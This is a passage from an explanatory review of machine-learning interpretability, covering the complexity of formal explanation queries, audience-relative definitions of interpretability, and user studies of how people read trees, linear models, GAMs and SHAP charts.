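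For trees, by contrast, four of the five queries take polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. The fifth, minimum sufficient reason, is NP-hard even for a single tree. The method for the other four takes each combination of one leaf per tree and checks whether any input could reach all of those leaves. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 64³ = 262,144 combinations, but 100 such trees have more than 10¹⁸⁰, so the polynomial bound is useful only when there are very few trees.

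Shrinking the base models doesn't generally make the queries easier, since all five stay hard even when every model in the ensemble is below some constant size. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. But if every tree makes a single test on a yes/no feature, their votes add up to a linear classifier, for which minimum changes and minimum sufficient reasons are easy to find.

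How hard it is to answer questions about an additive model depends on its inputs and on how its curves are built. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that when each input has only a few possible values, minimum changes and minimum sufficient reasons are easy to compute for every kind of GAM they studied. With continuous inputs, both remain easy if the curves are splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomials. They become intractable if each curve comes from a boosted ensemble or a neural network, as in the two GAMs that Billa et al. benchmarked.

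To guarantee that an output can't change, a computer needs the exact highest and lowest points of each curve. A plot drawn from 1,000 points can miss a narrow spike between two of them, so in this case the complexity result reflects a real risk that a reader of the plots could overlook. The result may surprise someone who reads GAMs by looking at their curves, because the plots look much the same however the curves were made.

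### Hard in the worst case, a second in practice

NP-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases, and the models people train may not be among them. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 datasets and used a solver for logical constraints to try to list all the minimum sufficient reasons for each sampled decision, stopping at 10,000. Where the search finished, the median time exceeded one second for only two datasets. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) likewise reports that finding irreducible sufficient reasons for random forests is hard in theory but feasible for forests of realistic size.

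SAT solvers are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. They often solve NP-complete problems quickly, so it is reasonable to ask whether polynomial time is the right cutoff. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language in which users can write their own explainability queries, and it accepts queries that take a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. By that standard, decision trees also count as interpretable when the question is to find a minimum sufficient reason.

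Arenas and colleagues also show that no family is easy for every question. In an earlier query language, they found fixed questions about decision trees at every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP and gets harder with no known limit. A defender of trees therefore has to say which questions matter, which complexity theory can't determine.

These results are also limited because they concern classes of models. Finding the minimum change is NP-complete for the class that includes the bank's two-neuron loan network, but that network has only three inputs, so the answer is easy to find. A theorem about how the work grows with size can't determine whether a particular trained network is interpretable. To find out, someone has to run the query on that network and time it.

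### When the answer is too long to read

An answer that a computer finds quickly may still be useless to a person. The bank's rule requires 13 of 25 conditions, so every sufficient reason for approval lists at least 13 conditions. A computer can find a minimum reason immediately because the rule is a linear classifier with equal weights. But an applicant who meets all 25 conditions has millions of equally short reasons, and none of them contains the rule. The query about changes is more useful here, because an applicant who meets 12 conditions learns that meeting one more would be enough.

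Audemard and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained trees. In the 12 datasets they report in detail, the median length of a minimum sufficient reason ranged from 6 items for a tree trained on COMPAS data to 22 for a tree that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s. One image of a digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some very different from one another. The irreducible sets of changes that would flip a decision were much shorter, with a median length of 2 to 4 items.

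Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, say that sufficient reasons are often too large to be practical, since people can handle only about four or five interacting variables. One remedy is to allow exceptions by using a probabilistic sufficient reason, which has to fix the output only with a chosen probability when the other features vary at random. Under the 25-condition rule, an applicant known to meet seven conditions has a 95% chance of approval if each remaining condition is equally likely to hold or not. For an applicant known to meet five, the chance is 87%. Accepting a 5% risk of error therefore cuts the reason from 13 conditions to seven.

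The shorter reasons are harder to find. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proved that even an irreducible probabilistic reason can't be computed in polynomial time for trees unless P equals NP. Dropping features one at a time no longer works. In one of the paper's examples, a tree gives a positive output unless exactly two of its three features are present. For an input with all three, fixing every feature guarantees a positive output. Fixing any two lowers the probability of a positive output to 1/2, but fixing none raises it to 5/8. If the required probability is 5/8, an algorithm that removes one feature at a time stops with all three, although the empty set also meets the requirement. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) adds that even a rough estimate of the length of the shortest probabilistic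 reason is hard to compute.

Work from 2026 gets around this by averaging over all inputs. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved that, on average, fixing an extra feature never makes the output less predictable. Dropping features one at a time therefore works again. It finds irreducible global reasons in polynomial time for trees, and even for neural networks if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. Koriche and Bounia object that when there are many features, such a dataset covers a negligible share of the possible inputs, so it can miss interactions between features. Their method covers all inputs, assuming that the features are independent, and only requires running the model. If the set of features must be small, it finds a nearly optimal one in a manageable time.

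These global reasons are short because the user limits their length, but how much they explain depends on the model. Suppose two applicants to the bank have the same answers on five of the 25 conditions, and their other answers are independent coin tosses. They get the same decision about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for two random applicants. Any five conditions give the same result, because the rule treats all 25 alike. Even the best five-condition explanation of this kind therefore explains very little about the decisions, although the rule itself can be stated in one sentence.

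The standard queries also cover every possible input, however unrealistic. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels may fail to be a sufficient reason only because the tree gives a different answer when the remaining pixels show part of a cat. Excluding such images requires a second model that recognizes realistic inputs, and that model may have to be a neural network. If it is, finding an irreducible sufficient reason for the tree goes from polynomial time to NP-hard. Some of the advantage of trees in the results table therefore depends on including unrealistic inputs.

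### What the ranking measures

Neural networks were bound to be at least as hard to query as trees and linear classifiers, because networks can express more functions compactly. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can imitate any logical circuit without becoming much larger, and a computer can quickly turn a tree or a linear classifier into an equivalent network. Any fast method for answering one of these queries about networks would therefore also work for trees and linear classifiers. The informative results are the size of the gaps and the differences between trees and linear models, which this argument does not predict.

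The test also favors some very large models. Suppose every model in a class is a full table of inputs and outputs. With n yes/no features, a table has 2ⁿ rows, and there are also 2ⁿ sets of features that might be a sufficient reason. A computer can check every set against every row in about as many steps as the square of the table's size, which counts as polynomial time. All the queries in the first table are therefore easy to answer for full tables, which do better by this measure than both trees and linear models. But the full table for the 25-condition rule is far too long to read, while the points score fits on a card.

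Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how well a formal measure matches folk beliefs about interpretability, and they don't claim to have found the right notion of it. They point out that most definitions refer to people, and they acknowledge that the ranking depends on the choice of queries. How hard the minimum change query is to compute matters in practice to a bank that has to give every rejected applicant a correct list of changes. It matters less to an applicant, who doesn't do the computation but has to understand the answer.

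## The view that interpretability depends on the audience and the purpose

The bank that computes a list of changes and the applicant who receives it need different things from the loan model. Some researchers conclude that a model can be interpretable only to a particular audience and for a particular purpose. Merry and colleagues similarly define an explanation relative to an audience and a purpose.

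### One word for several aims

Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for interpretability when accuracy leaves out something they care about. A company may want its hiring model to be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but it can't easily turn ethics into a number for the training algorithm to maximize. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such a problem incomplete, and they distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but a bank can't do the same for a notion of fairness too abstract to write down in full.

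Accuracy leaves out different things in different cases, and the remedies differ too. Trust alone can mean several things. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, test results are enough, and nobody has to understand the model. If it means feeling at ease, a familiar kind of model may help even if understanding it serves no other purpose. If it means being willing to hand over control, that willingness depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Nothing is lost by relying on a model that makes mistakes only where people do, but one that fails on cases people find easy still needs supervision. Rudin and colleagues add that a readable model may also give people reason to distrust it.

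Other people want to learn about causes. A regression can show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, but something unmeasured might cause both, and reading the regression can't rule that out. At best, the regression suggests a hypothesis for scientists to test.

Lenders want a model to keep working after people respond to it. Suppose someone owes $2,000 on a credit card with a $4,000 limit, and the card company raises the limit to $8,000. The debt falls from 50% of the limit to 25%, which can improve a credit score even though the borrower is no more able to repay. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO acknowledges that people can manipulate its ratings.

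These aims can conflict. A rejected applicant wants to know exactly what lowered the score, to contest or improve it. The more precisely the lender answers, the easier it is for applicants to raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers.

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, shows that whether a linear model counts as interpretable depends on the question being asked. The model is interpretable in that it is simple, and a post hoc method may be able to produce verbal reasons for its predictions. However, the model does not explain what its predictions depend on in the world. The answers are nearly the opposite for human decision-makers, who can explain their actions in terms of how the world works, although nobody can follow the mechanism in their heads.

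Lipton also complains that researchers often cite doctors who won't accept a neural network's diagnosis but rarely ask what those doctors want. Some demands can't be met by any explanation. If borrowers insist that whatever judges them must understand what a loan is, no explanation of a model trained only to predict repayment will satisfy them.

### A transparent model that people misread

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, start from the audience instead of the purpose. They point out that calling a model too complicated to understand assumes an observer, so they place models on a spectrum of opacity where a model's position depends on the observer.

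They also distinguish transparency from comprehension. Anyone can inspect how a transparent model works, but to comprehend it they must also reason correctly about what they see. Sokol and Vogt use a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

explainability = reasoning(transparency | context).

The context includes what the model is for and what its audience already knows. A person or an algorithm can do the reasoning.

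A large decision tree is transparent but too big for people to take in. An algorithm can help by comparing two neighboring leaves. If their paths differ only in the last test, changing the answer to that test moves an applicant from one leaf to the other, which gives a short and exact explanation. Such reasoning helps little with a sparse linear model whose inputs are embeddings, which are numbers that a neural network computes from text or images. Individually, these numbers usually mean nothing to people.

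Small trees can mislead people too. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people asked to name the most important feature in a tree tended to pick the one at the top. This can be a mistake. The bank's three-condition tree tests income first, but the rule is "two out of three", so income counts no more than a steady job or a clean payment record.

People usually argue for interpretability by design on the grounds that the explanation comes straight from the model. On this view, that is a drawback, because it leaves developers little freedom to adapt the explanation to a new audience. A post hoc tool can present the same model to an engineer as a chart and to a customer as a sentence. Sokol and Vogt still consider post hoc explanations from a separate model unsuitable for high-stakes uses, because nobody can guarantee that they accurately reflect the original model.

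Sokol and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. Their examples support "not sufficient" better than "necessary". They accept that a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with one more year in your job", can be true of a model that nobody can inspect. An applicant who only wants to know what to change can understand that explanation without transparency. Sokol and Vogt could reply that the applicant understands only one decision, not the model, but if purpose matters, that may be all the applicant needs to understand.

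### Constraints chosen for a domain

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) complained that interpretability research had strayed from the needs of real problems. Rudin and colleagues account for those needs by defining an interpretable model as one that obeys a set of constraints, chosen for its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They compare interpretability to predictive performance, which researchers also measure in many ways, and think trying to list every measure of either would be futile.

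Besides the penalty for being hard to read, training can include a constraint that every acceptable model must meet. It looks for the function f in a set F that minimizes

average error(f) + C × penalty(f), subject to constraint(f).

Developers can impose a requirement through the set F, the penalty or the constraint.

| Requirement | One way to impose it |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | add C to the total for each feature the model uses, or allow at most five features |
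| Monotonicity | require that predicted risk never falls when blood pressure rises and everything else stays the same |
| Additivity | let F contain only sums of one-feature curves |

A penalty can shrink an unwanted weight without eliminating it, as a constraint would. Suppose the pneumonia model is linear, and its error depends on the asthma weight w through the term (w + 0.5)². The best fit is w = −0.5, which wrongly makes asthma look protective. Doctors could impose the constraint w ≥ 0, and training would then give w = 0. They could instead add a penalty of C to the error for each unit by which w falls below zero. With C = 0.6, the best weight is −0.2, so asthma still looks protective, but less so. The negative weight disappears once C reaches 1. Removing it by either method makes the model fit the hospital's records slightly worse but makes it safer for deciding who needs care first.

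Constraints can be strict or light. Sparse trees and sparse linear models meet strict constraints, and people can follow their whole calculation. Rudin and colleagues usually prefer these models for tabular data, where each feature means something on its own. They call a model partially interpretable if people can understand only some of its calculations, or only its predictions. A very light constraint might require a large neural network never to lower its estimate of a patient's risk when blood pressure rises. Doctors would then know one thing about the network that holds for every patient, but perhaps nothing else about it.

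Some uses need no constraints. One of Rudin and colleagues' examples is software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. It needs none because a person can check and correct the outline afterwards.

A model can obey every constraint in this definition and still confuse its readers. Rudin and colleagues accept that a model trained under these constraints may not be interpretable enough to use, and that developers may have to revise their definition several times with domain experts. Sokol and Vogt object that the definition suits engineers and domain experts but neglects everyone else.

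### Three premises about the user

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) try to make the audience part of the mathematics. They start with premises about what a particular user can understand, and derive from them a way to measure interpretability and a way to build models. Different premises give different theories. They compare this to the way changing Euclid's postulates gives different geometries.

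They work out in detail the case of a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions.

The first is that the model and the user share the same concepts. If the user thinks one apple is bigger than another, the model must also give that apple a higher score for "size". Only the order of the scores matters, because their units are arbitrary.

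Second, the model's output must depend only on the shared concepts. In symbols,

f(g·z) = f(z)

for every change g to the input z that leaves all the concepts the same. If a model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, a different background must not change the answer.

The third premise is that the model combines the concepts only in ways the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly well defined, but nobody can think it through. Barbiero and colleagues describe a manageable family of functions by a transformation that leaves its members unchanged. For linear functions, the transformation replaces the output at c with the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side:

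f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)].

The function f(c) = c² fails this test. At c = 3 with δ = 1, the average of 16 and 4 is 10, but f(3) is 9.

This test checks the shape of a function but not its size, so a linear model with 10,000 concepts would pass. Ruling that model out requires a limit on the number of concepts, which again raises the question of what a person can hold in mind. Barbiero and colleagues can express such a limit but don't derive one.

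In their comparison of methods, logistic regression and decision trees, which are usually considered interpretable, meet none of the three premises, because they simply assume that their inputs already match the user's concepts. That assumption is reasonable for an applicant's age and income, but not for pixels.

Developers can impose the premises through penalties or build them into the model's structure, as they can with Rudin and colleagues' constraints. Barbiero and colleagues have applied the approach to small language models.

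### One heart score, two readers

Suppose a hospital uses the following points score to decide whether someone with heart failure should stay in overnight. The numbers are invented.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Ejection fraction below 40% | 2 |
| Creatinine above 2 mg/dL | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 | 1 |
| Age over 75 | 1 |

A total of 3 or more means that the patient stays.

For a cardiologist, the score meets all three premises. Each finding has the same meaning in the model as it does to the cardiologist, nothing else affects the output, and anyone can add four small numbers.

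Some patients know what age and blood pressure are but have never heard of ejection fraction or creatinine. For such a patient, the first premise fails because two of the four findings are unfamiliar. The second premise fails too. Suppose two 70-year-olds both have a blood pressure of 120. One has an ejection fraction of 35% and a creatinine level of 2.3, scores 4 and stays. The other has values of 55% and 1.0, scores 0 and goes home. To the patient, they look like two identical people who were treated differently.

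The third premise still holds, because the patient can add up points as well as the cardiologist can. Making the model smaller would therefore help only if it removed the two unfamiliar findings. A nurse could help by explaining that ejection fraction is the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and that creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. The patient could then follow the score without any change to the model.

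Whether the score is interpretable to the cardiologist can also depend on the purpose. The cardiologist can't use it to tell whether treating the kidneys would make this patient safer, because its points reflect associations in past records, not the effects of treatment.

### Choosing an easy audience

If interpretability is always relative to an audience and a purpose, a company can choose ones that make its product look good. The maker of the heart score could advertise it as interpretable and, when patients complained, reply that it meant interpretable to cardiologists. The maker of a large neural network could name its own engineers as the audience, or choose an easy purpose such as checking the arithmetic. Barbiero and colleagues even allow the audience to be another AI system, which might follow calculations that no person could.

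*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that developers who tune explanations to please people may produce ones that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compares these to explanations that attribute college admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is racial or gender discrimination.

This view also makes models harder to compare. If cardiologists can understand one score and patients can understand another, neither score is more interpretable overall. One model is clearly more interpretable only if it works for every audience and purpose that the other does, and for at least one more.

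Defenders of the view can reply that naming an audience and a purpose makes a claim testable. A hospital could check in an afternoon whether emergency nurses can work out a score within a minute and get it right 95% of the time. It couldn't test the claim that the score "is interpretable" until someone specified what would count as failure.

Barbiero and colleagues sort claims by whether people can test them with mathematics, by running the model, or by studying users. For instance, they tested the first premise by asking image-reading models which of two pictures was redder. Two of the models could change their answer when the pictures swapped places. They argue that once the premises are fixed, how far a model meets them is a formal question that needs no user study. That is true of checking the model against the premises, but someone still has to study people to learn what they mean by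 "red" and which combinations of concepts they can handle.

Testability doesn't prevent a company from choosing an easy audience, but it makes the choice visible. Patients can see that a claim about cardiologists doesn't cover them. A hospital could go further by fixing the audience and the task before it invites offers. It could then test every score offered with the same nurses on the same task, which would also make the scores comparable.

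Räz gives another reason why interpretability can depend on audience and purpose without being arbitrary. A person's grasp of a model must be something others can teach, learn and check, so a feeling of understanding is not enough. The patient who feels reassured by the heart score but can't say what would change its result has not understood it.

### Whether to drop the word

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Krishnan (2020) goes further, arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that treating it as the goal can lead them to overlook other solutions. For example, a bank could test its model for sex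 discrimination by changing only the applicant's sex on thousands of applications and comparing the decisions, without anyone having to interpret the model.

Krishnan argues, in part, that a causal account of an output may not justify it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. Pedeferri also quotes Krishnan as acknowledging that the paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

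The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reply that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop trying to define interpretability, and they propose their own definition. They argue that a complete list of a neural network's calculations explains its output however long the list is, because a complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. To interpret is to turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this distinction artificial, since researchers who want to interpret a model usually have no explanation to simplify and are trying to understand the model itself.

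Beisbart and Räz also think Krishnan reaches this conclusion too quickly. Understanding may be valuable for its own sake, and even if it is only a means, it may be useful for many purposes, like money. People save money without knowing everything they will spend it on, and a hospital may likewise want a readable model before it knows what will go wrong.

Lipton agrees with Krishnan that researchers should say which property they mean rather than rely on the word "interpretability". This advice works well when people can state a goal and test for it, as the bank can with discrimination by sex. It works less well when they can't list their goals in advance, a situation Doshi-Velez and Kim call incomplete. A hospital that replaced interpretability with a list of specific tests might not have thought to test how its pneumonia model treated asthma.

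## What experiments with people show about size and model type

Some of the disagreement about interpretability is factual. People who judge interpretability by a model's size expect smaller models to be easier to understand, and people who judge it by type expect readers to interpret linear models, GAMs and trees correctly. Researchers have tested both expectations on several thousand people.

The experiments have not all measured the same thing. Some asked participants to predict a model's output, and others tested whether participants could spot when the model was wrong. Some asked how confident participants felt, or tested whether they made better decisions with the model's help. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

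### More rules or more new concepts

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity make a decision set harder to use. A decision set is like a rule list, but its rules have no order, so a reader can apply each one without checking the ones before it. The rules described either the food that imaginary aliens liked or the medicines that suited their symptoms, which kept participants from relying on what they already knew.

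Participants chose a food or medicine that fit the rules, checked whether a suggested one did, and said whether changing one fact about the alien would change the result of that check. The researchers asked them to put accuracy first and speed second. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, but analyzed only 367. Nearly all the rest had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who were fairly good at following rules.

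| What the researchers added | Range tested | Extra time, medical version | Extra time, recipe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 1 to 5 | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more item in the rules' conclusions | 2 to 5 | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more rule | 2 to 10 | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more repetition of a relevant term | 2 to 5 | 1.9 seconds (may be chance) | 0.9 seconds (may be chance) |

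New concepts slowed people most. A concept was a combination of observations, such as "coughing or feverish", that the rules could use as a unit. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds to an answer, while going from two rules to ten added about 9 seconds. Answer times rose with length in both the recipe and medical versions. According to the paper's text, this effect was statistically significant only in the recipe version, but its table of results gives stronger evidence for the medical version.

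People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each combination in full than when they used a name for it, which surprised the researchers. The participants hadn't already learned the names, so they had to look each one up, and the added definitions made the model longer. Miller's work on chunks might suggest that names would help, since one name takes up less room in memory than everything it stands for, but a name works as a chunk only after someone has learned it.

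None of these additions had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think that people who had been told to be accurate took more time instead of making more mistakes. They advise developers to worry less about repeated terms, which researchers had worked hard to reduce, and more about length and new concepts.

### Two visible weights or eight

Size had a clearer effect on accuracy when people had to do arithmetic. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions.

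Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each. The two models made the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from how accurate it was.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights guessed worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high.

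People who couldn't see the weights had watched the model price ten apartments, so they could base their guesses on those prices. Those who saw eight weights had to do eight multiplications to work out each prediction. The weight for the total number of rooms was negative, and the researchers suspect that this confused people. The result supports the size view, but it also shows that publishing a model's weights can make its predictions harder to guess.

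### A formula for interpretability

A developer who penalizes complexity has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to learn these penalties from survey answers. They recruited 334 people through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and asked each of them eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph. The others asked how the formula behaves as one input varies, for instance whether it is always defined.

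People also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers grouped similar formulas, multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, and fitted a linear model to the 73 results:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4s − 4.5c.

Here ℓ is the number of symbols (variables, constants and operations), n is the number of operations, s is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines, and c is the number of times one of these operations beyond arithmetic appears directly inside another.

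Each extra feature in a weighted sum adds a weight, a variable, a multiplication and an addition, which together lower the score by 1.8 points. A sum of two features scores 76.2 and a sum of eight scores 65.4. Taking a sine lowers the score by 4.1 points, more than adding two features does. By this measure, counting symbols or weights leaves out most of what makes a formula hard.

The formula accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores, and it can't be used for large models. For example, it gives a weighted sum of 45 features a negative score, which is impossible because the scores are percentages. The formulas in the survey were all much shorter than that sum.

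A bigger problem is that the score mixes correctness with confidence. A formula scores 33% if everyone gets it right with a third of full confidence, or if only a third of people get it right but everyone is fully confident. In the first case readers might check their answers, but in the second many would act on a wrong one.

Virgolin and colleagues then used their formula to guide an automated search for models on 13 datasets. This search often found more accurate models than one that only minimized length. The researchers judged by eye that its models were also at least as readable, but did not test them on new readers.

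### Working through trees, regressions and networks by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues compared model types directly. They recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models had two to five inputs, with names like a and b so that nobody could guess from experience.

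Participants got the tree as a diagram to follow, and the regression and the network as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum. After working out an output, they had to say what the output would be if one input changed. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
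|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The ranking matches the common belief about which models are interpretable. For the network, people's answers after a change were statistically no better than guesses. On the first question, though, the small gap between the regression and the network could have been due to chance.

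These figures count against the strong claim that people can always simulate a linear model. More than a third of participants got the regression wrong, even with at most five inputs and a worksheet. The worksheet may have caused some of the errors. Its last step was to compute 1/(1 + 2.7^−total) and check whether the result exceeded 0.5. The result exceeds 0.5 exactly when the total is positive, so people could have skipped the hardest calculation, but the worksheet didn't include this shortcut.

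The experiment also can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of size. Slack and colleagues counted the basic operations each model needed per input. Accuracy on trees fell as the count rose, but it showed no clear trend within the regressions or within the networks. The networks all needed more operations than the regressions did, so people may have done worse on them because of the model type or because of the size. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one.

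### A black box that comes with a summary

A later comparison found no overall advantage for the model types accepted as interpretable. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) ran two studies with 168 people each. In one study, people who worked in schools used models that predict which students will fail, and in the other, people who worked in real estate used models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one random forest and one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. Some of the random forests came with charts from SHAP, software that computes Shapley values.

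Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house, and then name the feature that most influenced the model's predictions overall. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the interpretable models and the random forests on either task. In both studies, people rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

People did especially badly on the second task when they saw a tree. In the school study, 78% of people who saw the tree correctly named first-year grades, compared with 94% for the regression and 96% for the random forest with SHAP. In the housing study, answers about the tree split almost evenly between three features, so at most 39% can have been right. Sokol and Vogt cite a tendency to pick the feature at the top of the tree, but some people also seem to have picked a feature because it was at the end of a branch.

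However, the random forests were not black boxes in the usual sense, because every participant got a summary of each feature's overall importance, whichever model they saw. This summary contained the answer to the second task. It also helps with the first, because someone who knows that first-year grades matter most can guess how a model will classify a student with excellent ones. Each person also answered only one question of each kind per model, so the studies could detect only fairly large differences.

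Much of the conflict with Slack and colleagues comes from a difference in tasks. Their participants had to carry out a network's calculation, while those in the later studies only had to anticipate what a random forest would do. Bell and colleagues compare the second task to using a television, which people can do without knowing how it produces a picture. Someone who thinks interpretability depends on model type could accept this and still say that the people who saw a random forest understood a summary of it, not the model itself.

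### The apartment with three bathrooms

Advocates of readable models usually expect people to notice when the model is wrong, as well as predict its outputs. The apartment experiments tested whether people noticed errors by using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high.

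In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inaccurate price than people who didn't, even though the weights gave them the information needed to work out what had gone wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The weights may have drawn people's attention away from the odd layout. People may also have anchored, meaning that they stayed close to a number they already had in mind. Those who could predict the model well had just written down a price that was much too high. People who couldn't see the weights tended to assume that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed a lower price, which may have helped their own estimates.

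In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. This time, seeing the weights did not significantly affect how much they corrected the model's mistakes.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction, so they had no guess to anchor on. Those who saw the weights still corrected the model less. Half the participants also saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

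The effect can therefore occur without people anchoring on their own guesses, so attention is the more likely cause. The researchers call this information overload. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are few by any estimate of working memory, so "distraction" may be a better word. The warning also told people exactly what to look at, so it is better evidence for a remedy than for a cause.

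Visible weights did help the researchers find the mistake. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing in the model how much a bathroom added to its predicted price. They were searching for a weakness in the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A readable model may therefore be very useful to an auditor without helping the person who uses it all day.

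### Data scientists and doctors

Most of these participants had no training, so a defender of GAMs or trees could say the models are meant for experts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Some used a GAM and read its curves directly, while the others used SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model.

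The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at work to see whether they would notice six common problems. For one of these, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as careless handling of missing data might do. This made the model's predictions jump at 38, but only four of the 11 questioned it. One participant using the GAM wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found about two and a half of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

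This matters for the argument that doctors who read through a GAM could find an error such as the wrong sign for asthma. The jump at 38 was just as easy to see, but seeing something odd in a curve is not enough if the reader then thinks of a reason it might be true.

In a survey of 197 data scientists, those who used a generalized additive model (GAM) answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. Both the model and the charts differed between the groups, so the results don't show that the GAM's additive form alone made the difference.

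Very few people in either group knew what the charts measured. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in charts of single predictions, and 1.9% in charts of single features. About half had no correct idea and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true answers in the data.

The researchers also rearranged the feature names for some participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially if they were using the GAM, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model's readiness above neutral.

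Doctors did better on a narrower test. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked doctors to judge statements about the curves and heat maps of a GA²M. The doctors were right in 83% of 360 answers and typically described themselves as "certain". Each statement had two options, so guessing would give 50%, and 83% is what one would expect if the doctors knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. They had more trouble with complicated curves, so size matters even among models of the same type.

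The two results are compatible. A doctor can see that risk climbs steeply after 60 without knowing what units the vertical axis uses. The doctor can then tell which patients' predicted risk is higher, but not how much higher.

Experience with machine learning seems to make people more cautious as well as more accurate. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more years of experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model to use. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and similarly found that novices explored interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts cared more about efficiency and caution. But experience is no guarantee, since one person with four years of it reported no red flags in the rearranged charts.

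### Feeling confident and deciding better

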